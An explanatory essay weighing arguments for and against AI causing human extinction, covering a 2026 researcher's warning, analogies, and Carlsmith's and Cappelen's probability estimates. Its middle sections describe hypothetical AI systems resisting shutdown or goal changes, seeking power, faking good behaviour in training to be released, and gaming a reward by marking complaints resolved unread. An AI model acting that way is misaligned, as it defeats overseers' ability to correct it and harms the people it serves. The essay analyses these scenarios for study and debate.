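# Could advanced AI destroy humanity? The arguments for and against, and the analogies used to make them

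## The claim, and how an argument or an analogy can support it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill every human being, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects in some other way. Most people who worry about it are thinking of future systems, not today's chatbots and software agents. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could improve its own intelligence, with each improvement helping it make the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for concern in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Researchers have never agreed about the risk. Some expect extinction if work continues on its present course, while others regard the subject as speculation that draws attention away from the harms AI already does.

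In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known public endorsement of the worry, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that many signatories had no stake in an AI company. But the statement gives no probability or date, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it as sincerely as someone who thought extinction nearly certain.

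### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people want), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that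 "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Neither man's post contained an argument that an outsider could check. Coxon described what his colleagues believe and worried about where competition will push them. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, and he had worked there for only four months. Hubinger's figure is his own, not his employer's. He later added that the risk from current models is low, which Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* included but much of the coverage left out. The two posts are decent evidence that well-informed people hold the belief, but they don't give the reasons a reader would need to judge whether it is true.

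Many people rejected the warning that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, called such predictions "prophecies" presented as forecasts, each resting on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (L.A. Times, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that he and his RAND colleagues could not rule out extinction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already called the idea "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024. The Pentagon also dismissed the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blamed the AI industry for imposing the whole story, but his criticism concerns motives more than whether the warning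 is correct.

### Different claims under one headline

Much of this quarrel runs together claims that differ in strength, in outcome and in date.

The claims differ in strength. Coxon wrote "could". Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, used "would" in the subtitle of their book, and the interviewer on PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd* challenged them on that word. Their claim is conditional, though, because the book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Coxon also attached a condition when he spoke to the BBC. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "strong chance" that everyone will die if progress does not slow down. Hubinger attached no condition, so his figure has to cover futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence as well as those in which somebody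 does.

The same person can hold a high conditional probability of extinction and a much lower unconditional one. Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence, if built, would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that there is a 20% chance of anyone building it within ten years. If AI can cause extinction in no other way, her overall probability for the decade is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Her 90% resembles Soares's view of superintelligence, while her 18% resembles Hubinger's view of the next ten years.

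"Could" is also confusing when used with a probability. Several outlets, including Financial Express, reported Hubinger's estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, that is the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the probability that it will do so. Hubinger almost certainly meant the second probability.

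The possible outcomes are also easy to confuse. Extinction is the death of every human being. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, and it need not involve any deaths. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes people who cede one decision after another to machines until they can no longer steer or even understand their future. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction, disempowerment and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides switch between the terms. Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms within one article, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticises the focus on existential risk,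 did much the same with "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

The slide between extinction and other outcomes happened again in September. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, on AI developers' belief that their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked with some exasperation what could be as bad as human extinction. Permanent subjugation is one possible answer, but the words in brackets still make Marks's claim easier to satisfy than Coxon's. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That is a claim about disempowerment, but Chivers (2026) reported it under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic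 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Press reports distorted the dates most. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The summary at the head of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's number with "this decade", although the article itself has the wording right. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed to a single whistleblower a chance of more than 10% by the next World Cup, combining Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which neither man had done. The deadline matters because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by fixing an objective measure and a date and then waiting. That method works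 poorly for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score one that came true. P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable. Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Some apparent opponents don't disagree once the versions of the claim are separated. Business Today reports that a contributor to *MIT Technology Review* argued there is "currently no realistic pathway grounded in present-day AI capabilities" by which AI could kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate is ">10% within the next decade". One person could hold both views, because the contributor was talking about present capabilities and Hubinger about systems that do not yet exist. Hubinger also rates the danger from present systems as low. Whether the two disagree depends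 on what the contributor thinks AI could do by 2036, which the quoted statement doesn't cover.

People who agree on whether AI will cause extinction can still disagree about why. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides expert opinion into three camps. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect superintelligence soon and expect humans to lose control of it. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect equally fast progress but think the builders will stay in control, so that whoever gets there first can overpower every rival. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without overturning the existing order. The last two camps both answer "no" to extinction, but evidence that would change minds in one might not in the other. Proof that progress is fast would trouble someone who expects only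 replacement, but not someone who already expects fast progress and trusts the engineers.

People can also confuse how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The mathematician Tim Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute while saying he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. (This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 times a population of just over eight billion is over eight million.) The calculation gives a good reason to look into a risk, but no reason to think the risk is large. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a related complaint, that once extinction enters the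 calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, whatever its probability.

### Superintelligence and misalignment

Most versions of the claim use two technical terms. A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning, science and persuasion. Amadori and colleagues note that some writers use a stricter definition, which requires more than the combined intelligence of humanity. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a less capable system that can do most of the tasks people do.

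The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he complains that pessimists extrapolate this quantity from animals to dull humans to smart humans and on to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argues that any real intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue until AI passes the human level. Alexander seems right that the argument doesn't require omniscience. But Pinker's point about experiment still has some force, because a system that is better at everything may still have to wait for a laboratory result, and how much that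 slows it down matters to any scenario in which it wins.

Misalignment is a mismatch, not necessarily malicious, between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Suppose a company trains a system to resolve customer complaints quickly, and the system learns to mark them as resolved without reading them. It does what the training rewarded, not what the company wanted. In a weak system, such a mismatch is a nuisance that somebody notices and fixes. The worry about extinction is that a superintelligence might also be misaligned and could stop anyone from fixing it. People also fear catastrophe without misalignment, since someone might use a perfectly obedient system to design a plague.

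### How an analogy argues

A step-by-step argument for extinction depends on every one of its premises. If the outcome needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33%. An analogy usually supports only one premise in such an argument. In setting out the standard case for misalignment, Swoboda and colleagues use the story of King Midas to support the step where people fail to say what they really want. The story doesn't support the later step, where the machine outgrows human control.

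Philosophers have worked out in some detail when an analogy supports a claim. Paul Bartha's entry on analogy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the basic form of the argument: a familiar case, the source, resembles another case, the target, in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Bad arguments can also take this form, so we need other criteria to identify the good ones.

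Mary Hesse gave an influential answer in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples compares sound with light. Echoes match reflections, loudness matches brightness and pitch matches colour. She called these likenesses horizontal relations. The vertical relations are the causal ones within each case, such as whatever it is about how sound travels that explains why it echoes. On her account, an analogy has force when the causal relations in the source case give reason to expect similar ones in the target. She also sorted features into a positive analogy (what the cases share), a negative analogy (where they are known to differ) and a neutral analogy (what nobody has yet checked). Predictions come from the neutral analogy, and they can be wrong. Sound needs a medium such as air, and nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light waves needed one too, which they called the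 ether. They were mistaken, even though the likenesses in Hesse's example are real.

Bartha's own theory has two basic requirements. The shared features must be clearly connected, in the source case, to the feature one wants to infer, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. One of his examples is the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann, who noticed in 1934 that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and it did. The guess was reasonable because both effects plausibly came from the same action of the drug on the body. Another example is Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets might well have inhabitants, since they circle the sun as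 the Earth does, take their light from it and in some cases have moons. Reid listed more similarities than Schaumann did, but he had no account of how circling a sun and having a moon produce inhabitants.

Four questions follow, and they can be put to any analogy about AI.

1. What mechanism produced the result in the source case?
2. Does the target case share that mechanism?
3. Which differences between the cases would weaken or break it?
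4. Does the comparison yield a possibility proof or a probability?

Bartha notes that when people call a conclusion "plausible" they may mean that it deserves to be taken seriously or that it is likely, and an analogy can support the first without supporting the second. A possibility proof is an example showing that something can happen, without showing how likely it is. A single real case is enough to refute the claim that such things never happen. Estimating a probability requires a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and a base rate, the share of those cases in which the event occurred. One vivid example doesn't provide a base rate, and neither do ten if someone collected them because they were vivid.

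We can apply the questions to a comparison Soares made in WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. He said that safety is for seat belts, and that people in a car careening towards a cliff edge should stop rather than discuss car safety. If the car does not brake, it goes over the edge and the fall kills the people inside. In AI development, Soares's cliff is the point at which AI systems speed up their own improvement and leave humans behind. A driver can see a cliff, but his opponents dispute whether this one exists. The comparison cannot show that it does, or how likely it is. It does support the conclusion that if there is a cliff, braking is better than relying on seat belts, which is quite good advice.

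An article in Homeland Security Newswire draws a more careful analogy between AI and the atomic bomb. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions would release energy faster than the air could shed it, and found that they would not. The article acknowledges that AI is different because it is software, spreads through open publication rather than fissile material, and is built by private companies. It claims only that AI calls for the same discipline of investigating a frightening hypothesis until there is enough evidence to make a decision. Those differences don't weaken such a modest claim. A further difference that does matter is that Bethe had equations for heat gained and lost, and nobody has anything like them for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

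### Whether to use analogies about AI at all

Some writers would drop most of these comparisons. In "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies" (2024), the AI researcher and forecaster Matthew Barnett accepts that an analogy can help to explain a concept. He objects that people offer analogies as arguments, or hear them as arguments, and come away thinking that someone has a specific and credible model of future AI when no one does. Writers can also choose an analogy to suit their conclusion, and an analogy chosen that way is not evidence for the conclusion. A writer who wants to alarm readers can liken AI to an alien species arriving on Earth. One who wants to reassure them can liken it to children or working dogs, because people build these systems, train them on human writing and shape them for human jobs.

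"AI is Like…" (2023), a review by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, collects 55 analogies for AI, including brains, alien minds, tools, weapons and stochastic parrots (systems that string words together without understanding them). Maas is concerned with how these comparisons influence lawmakers and judges. Calling AI a weapon suggests arms control, for example, while calling it a product suggests liability law. He draws on earlier disputes over internet policy, in which the choice of metaphor affected how courts read existing rules. Mitchell similarly objects in the L.A. Times to using words such as "thinking" and "understanding" for what computers do. Her warning also applies to reassuring words such as "tool", a metaphor that suggests an object that does nothing until somebody uses it.

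A theory of the mechanism, where one exists, is a better guide to an unprecedented event than any analogy. Bethe and Konopinski faced such an event and got their answer from a theory of this kind. There is none yet for superintelligence, and there are no past cases to count, since humans have never gone extinct and nobody has built a superintelligence. The usual defence of analogies, that there is nothing else to go on, is therefore right about superintelligence for now, but not about unprecedented events in general. People who refuse to draw analogies also tend to rely on one without saying so, most often that AI will turn out like earlier technologies.

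Barnett's objection is still a reason to apply the four questions to reassuring analogies as well as frightening ones, because the questions test one analogy at a time and a reader cannot use them to tell how many others a writer passed over. The working dog is one reassuring analogy. Dogs live peaceably with people because breeders, over many generations, kept the animals whose behaviour they liked and could overpower the ones they did not. A company training a superintelligence could also select for behaviour it liked, at least as far as it could see what it was selecting, but it could not count on being able to overpower the system.

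## The argument from AI systems with the wrong goals

The central argument for extinction from AI needs neither a malicious machine nor a malicious user, only a misaligned system that has become too capable for people to correct. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group that studies how AI will develop, opens with a version of the argument. With the premises numbered, it goes roughly like this:

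1. People will build very capable AI systems.
2. Those systems will pursue goals, by making plans and carrying them out.
3. Their goals will conflict with human welfare.
4. They will be able to prevail over anyone who tries to stop them.

If all four are true, AI systems will control the future instead of humans, an outcome called disempowerment. To argue that this would lead to extinction, writers usually add that people would be a threat to such systems because they might switch them off, or that people use land and energy the systems could put to other purposes.

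### Capable systems that pursue goals

People usually believe the first premise because more data and computing power have steadily produced better systems over the past decade. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI systems now help to build their successors, and that the coding agents AI engineers rely on may be an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. They count the philosopher David Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" among the strongest work on the other side. Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, because good ideas become harder to find and one slow step can hold up all the others. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that technology has long helped to improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show how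 fast it will run.

These objections are mostly about the speed of progress, and the argument can hold even if progress is slow. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of systems with human-level abilities could be dangerous without any superintelligence if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

The second premise has a commercial rationale, because a customer can give an objective to a system that plans, while a person has to work out what to ask a system that only answers questions. Grace objects that "goal-directed" covers everything from a thermostat to an ideal utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever scores best on a single scale of value. Only agents close to the ideal maximiser have a clear reason to want control of everything. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge list of reflexes (if in the hallway,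 move north) and tidies the house reliably, but never looks for a strange new way to get it tidier. Many customers might prefer that robot, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

One well-known argument is that capable AI systems will become more like maximisers even if they don't start out that way. An agent with circular preferences, who would pay to swap pears for oranges, oranges for apples and apples for pears, can be made to repeat these trades until it has no money left, so a smart agent should make its preferences consistent. In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?", the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that this argument fails to show that advanced AI will act like a maximiser. Grace adds that an agent may repair one inconsistency by creating another.

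Defenders can reply that the argument for catastrophe requires much less than ideal maximisation. Grace concedes that people, who are not utility maximisers either, come close enough to be alarming. Her sketch of a harmless market is also out of date, because she pictured demand mainly for systems that turn an input into an output, such as GPT and the image generator DALL-E, and companies now sell agents. But she is right that nobody knows how goal-directed a system would have to be to cause a disaster, or how far ahead its goals would have to extend. For example, a player who wants only to win her current timed chess game has no reason to spend it accumulating resources.

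### Why intelligence would not correct a bad goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. It is a reply to a natural objection to the third premise, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a cruel or pointless goal was not worth pursuing. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith illustrates the thesis in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagines a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As the program becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but it never concludes that the proper aim of chess is to win, or that it ought to be relieving poverty instead.

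The orthogonality thesis is weaker than people on both sides often suppose. Carlsmith credits David Chalmers with observing that it concerns only what is possible in principle, and is compatible with a strong tendency for intelligent systems to end up with similar goals. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that any actual system's goals will be bad. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more ambitious objection, that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the orthogonality thesis is about skill at achieving given ends, while the prediction of superintelligence is about a general intelligence that might include reflecting on the ends themselves. This objection seems less damaging, because a system with superhuman skill at achieving ends and no inclination to reflect on them would be dangerous enough.

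Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from 2003, illustrates the same point. Someone gives a superintelligence the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change the goal, because a change would mean fewer paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It uses people's bodies and farmland as material, without any hostility towards people.

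Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment rather than an analogy, because it isn't based on a real case. He stipulates that an AI has the goal of making paperclips, pursues it single-mindedly and is powerful enough to win, then works out what would follow. The exercise shows that an AI could cause extinction without hating people, and that a trivial goal can be as deadly as a wicked one. It cannot show that anyone will build such a system. The objection that no company would ask for unlimited paperclips is therefore a good reply only to someone who treats the story as a forecast.

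### Whether goals lead to power-seeking

A melted-down nuclear reactor does terrible damage, but as Carlsmith says, the contamination is not trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. He thinks a misaligned AI system might try to do both. His reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers take care, the robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and will try to acquire more computing power, because that would help it play better. Bostrom's later list of intermediate goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

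The conflict with people comes from competition for resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they would come into conflict if there were not enough energy for both projects.

The instrumental convergence thesis implies that an agent has some reason to seek power, but not how strong that reason is. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, compares the agent with a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. To conclude that AI would destroy humanity, Svarc says, one needs the much stronger claim that for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best option is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. Grace makes the same point using her own search for romance. Taking over the universe would no doubt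 help her find it, but would be so difficult and take so many resources that it isn't worth considering.

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in "Instrumental Divergence". He supposed that an agent's desires are picked at random and asked which choices then become more likely to be rational. He found a tendency to preserve one's present desires, leave less to chance and keep future options open. He found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, and judged that the result only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad's "What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show" raises similar doubts about theorems offered as proof that AI agents would seek power. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophe, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini accordingly state the power-seeking argument with the proviso "under certain assumptions".

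There are two decent replies. The first is that the difficulties that make world conquest absurd for Grace would be far smaller for a superintelligence. She accepts this, but asks whether they would be small enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne gave the second in a later article answering Svarc and other critics. They accept that instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that AI would destroy humanity, but say that circumstances could give AI systems further reasons to do so. For example, companies may constantly delete AI systems and replace them with better ones, which would give those systems more reason to resist than Gallow's randomly chosen agent has. Svarc had also observed that nation-states seek power and have conflicting goals without wiping one another out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states deter each other because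 each can do the other serious harm, and that humans may not be able to threaten a superintelligence in the same way.

### How wrong a goal has to be

People disagree about values, often sharply, and mostly survive it. Grace infers that human values span a range, and that an AI system whose values fell within that range, or slightly outside it, would not necessarily be worse than a powerful stranger. So the fact that nobody can align AI perfectly doesn't show that AI would destroy humanity. The danger depends on whether training gets an AI system's values close enough to human ones, and nobody knows how close is enough.

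Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, because leaving out a single component can ruin the whole. For example, a future designed without regard for boredom might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a missing nose ruins a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People leave things out when they list human values from memory, while a system that learns from many examples tends to make small errors everywhere, which may do no harm.

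This is a good answer to the claim about fragility, but the faces show only that AI can learn what people value. Like the program that loses at chess, a system may understand what people want and still pursue something else. Grace acknowledges the worst case, in which a system behaves well in training because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and more examples of human values would only make it better at pretending to share them.

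### Whether intelligence brings power

The fourth premise often rests on an analogy with humans, who are said to dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this misidentifies the source of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can have drinks brought from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people worked out and passed on, and from the trade and institutions that connect him with them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among them. By Grace's argument, we should not expect a system somewhat more intelligent than one person to outdo a whole society.

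But software could acquire most of what Alice lacked. It can learn from a large share of what people have written, and whoever runs it can make copies. Carlsmith also mentions that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles. Grace herself expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating. Her objection is much weaker against a very large number of clever machines than against one.

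For her, the remaining question is how much work AI systems can do in total. If all the AI systems in the world can together do only slightly more than one John von Neumann, they can't take over, but if they can do as much as a million human civilisations, they probably can. The answer also depends on how much of that work goes towards the systems' own goals, whether people let them hold money and positions of trust, and how well humans can do with obedient AI tools of their own.

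### The comparison with corporations

Grace also replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give one exactly the goals that society would choose. A company that cared only about revenue would harm people when doing so increased revenue. Corporations are also more capable than any individual, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should destroy humanity. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to kill everyone, so something must be missing from the argument.

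Corporations, unlike AI systems, consist of people. Carlsmith says that human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a corporation made up entirely of machines. A company that decided to exterminate humanity would need its employees to cooperate, and it would lose the customers it depends on. Grace expects this reply and rightly answers that the argument about AI should then include this difference. The fourth premise should be that the systems can both prevail and do without people, who now mine the metals, build the chips and keep the power stations running. AI systems might meet this stronger condition much later than the others, or never.

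Corporations are powerful agents with imperfect goals, and they have coexisted with humans for centuries. The analogy refutes any claim that such agents must destroy us, but it provides little evidence about how likely AI is to do so, because AI systems would lack the feature that restrains corporations.

### Carlsmith's six estimates

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise in a version of the argument. This version concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

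| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
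| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final figure is the probability of existential catastrophe by this route, not of extinction. The two estimates of 40% reflect most of Carlsmith's optimism. On the third premise, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that testing would reveal many problems before release, and that regulation, liability and self-preservation would discourage reckless companies. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of losing control of the world, and that people might respond in time.

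A more pessimistic reader who doubles both of those figures to 80% gets a total of 20.6%, and a more optimistic one who halves them gets 1.3%, though both accept the same argument and leave the other four inputs unchanged. Raising both figures from 40% to 57% brings the total to about 10%. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he did not attribute the change to those two premises in particular. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that the people he discussed it with were mostly friends and colleagues who were already concerned.

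A figure this unstable isn't much use as a forecast. It is more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who arrive at 1% and 20% can look down the table and see where their estimates differ.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask what would save humanity, and consider four possibilities. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy us. In the oversight story, some systems have goals that do give them a reason, but people can reliably detect and disable those systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is found by multiplying together each one's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have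 failed.

With four failures at 50% each, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives every safeguard only a 10% chance of working gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each of them 90% gets one in ten thousand. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times higher than the pessimist's. It is the chance of destruction that differs by that factor. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.)

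"AI Survival Stories" argues that strong optimism is unreasonable because each account of how humanity might survive has its own difficulties. A ban would require rivals to agree to stop when each has a motive to continue. Accidents helped to end the airship and slowed nuclear power, but no such restraint has lasted a thousand years. Alignment requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy us, but a company whose systems ignored humanity and pursued mathematics would go on to build something more profitable. Oversight depends on fallible people and on switches that may not work, and even small risks of failure add up over time.

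The last point matters a lot because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, and to about 63% over a thousand years. The similarity between the two papers' figures of 5% and 6.25% is therefore a coincidence. The figures also cover different outcomes, since Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices as destruction.

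People usually assume that humanity will survive and ask what might end it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomes the reversal of this starting point. Cappelen and colleagues hope that the reversal shifts the burden of proof onto sceptics. It may well get sceptics to state their assumptions, but it can't make destruction more likely. Svarc suspects that the paper assumes AI will destroy humanity by default unless alignment prevents it, which is part of what is in dispute.

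### What the multiplication can miss

Long chains can make a risk look smaller than it is if their steps are correlated but treated as independent. A reader who gives the pessimist and the strong optimist of the previous example a 50% chance each of being right should put the chance that the first safeguard fails at 50%. If it fails, that is evidence for the pessimist, so she should raise the chance that the second fails to 82%. The probability that all four fail and humanity is destroyed is about 33%, rather than the 6.25% she would get by multiplying four independent 50% chances.

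The method is sound in principle, because each probability is supposed to assume that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to imagine having learned that a premise is true, so they write down 50% again. They also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding a step tends to lower the final probability even when that step is almost inevitable. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to check for it by compressing his six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admits that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six, and also points out that a short argument can hide steps that have to happen.

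A list of steps to catastrophe can underestimate the risk because it leaves out other routes. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Omissions from a list of ways to survive have the opposite effect. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, therefore treats the first method as giving a lower bound and the second an upper bound, and recommends using both. His main example of an omitted way to survive is a world with many superintelligent systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. If it had a 50% chance of coming true, the estimated risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3%.

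They doubt that many more are missing. If you estimate the chance that a friend will come to your party by listing the reasons she might stay away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, you may forget one, but your estimate should still be roughly right because you have been to many parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live through superintelligence, so there is less reason to trust the list. Dung's bounds also hold only if their inputs are right, and his lower bound covers the period to 2070, while his upper bound covers thousands of years.

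### From "could" to "would"

Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and end up close to certainty. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI system's behaviour scores well, rather than designing its goals, and that whatever goals result will be strange. They support this with a comparison to evolution. Hardly any strange goal, they argue, is best served by a world full of thriving humans. They expect a superintelligence to win the resulting conflict, though nobody can say how, just as a novice can expect to lose to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves. They also argue that people would get no second try, because a safety method would have to work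 on the first system capable of taking over after being tested only on systems that were not.

On this view, humanity survives only if a long list of things goes right, so there is no reason to estimate the risk of doom by multiplying middling probabilities. The difference from Carlsmith can still be expressed in his terms. If the systems exist and people have strong incentives to build them, a combined probability of 95% for his remaining four premises requires an average of nearly 99% for each, and he put two of them at 40%.

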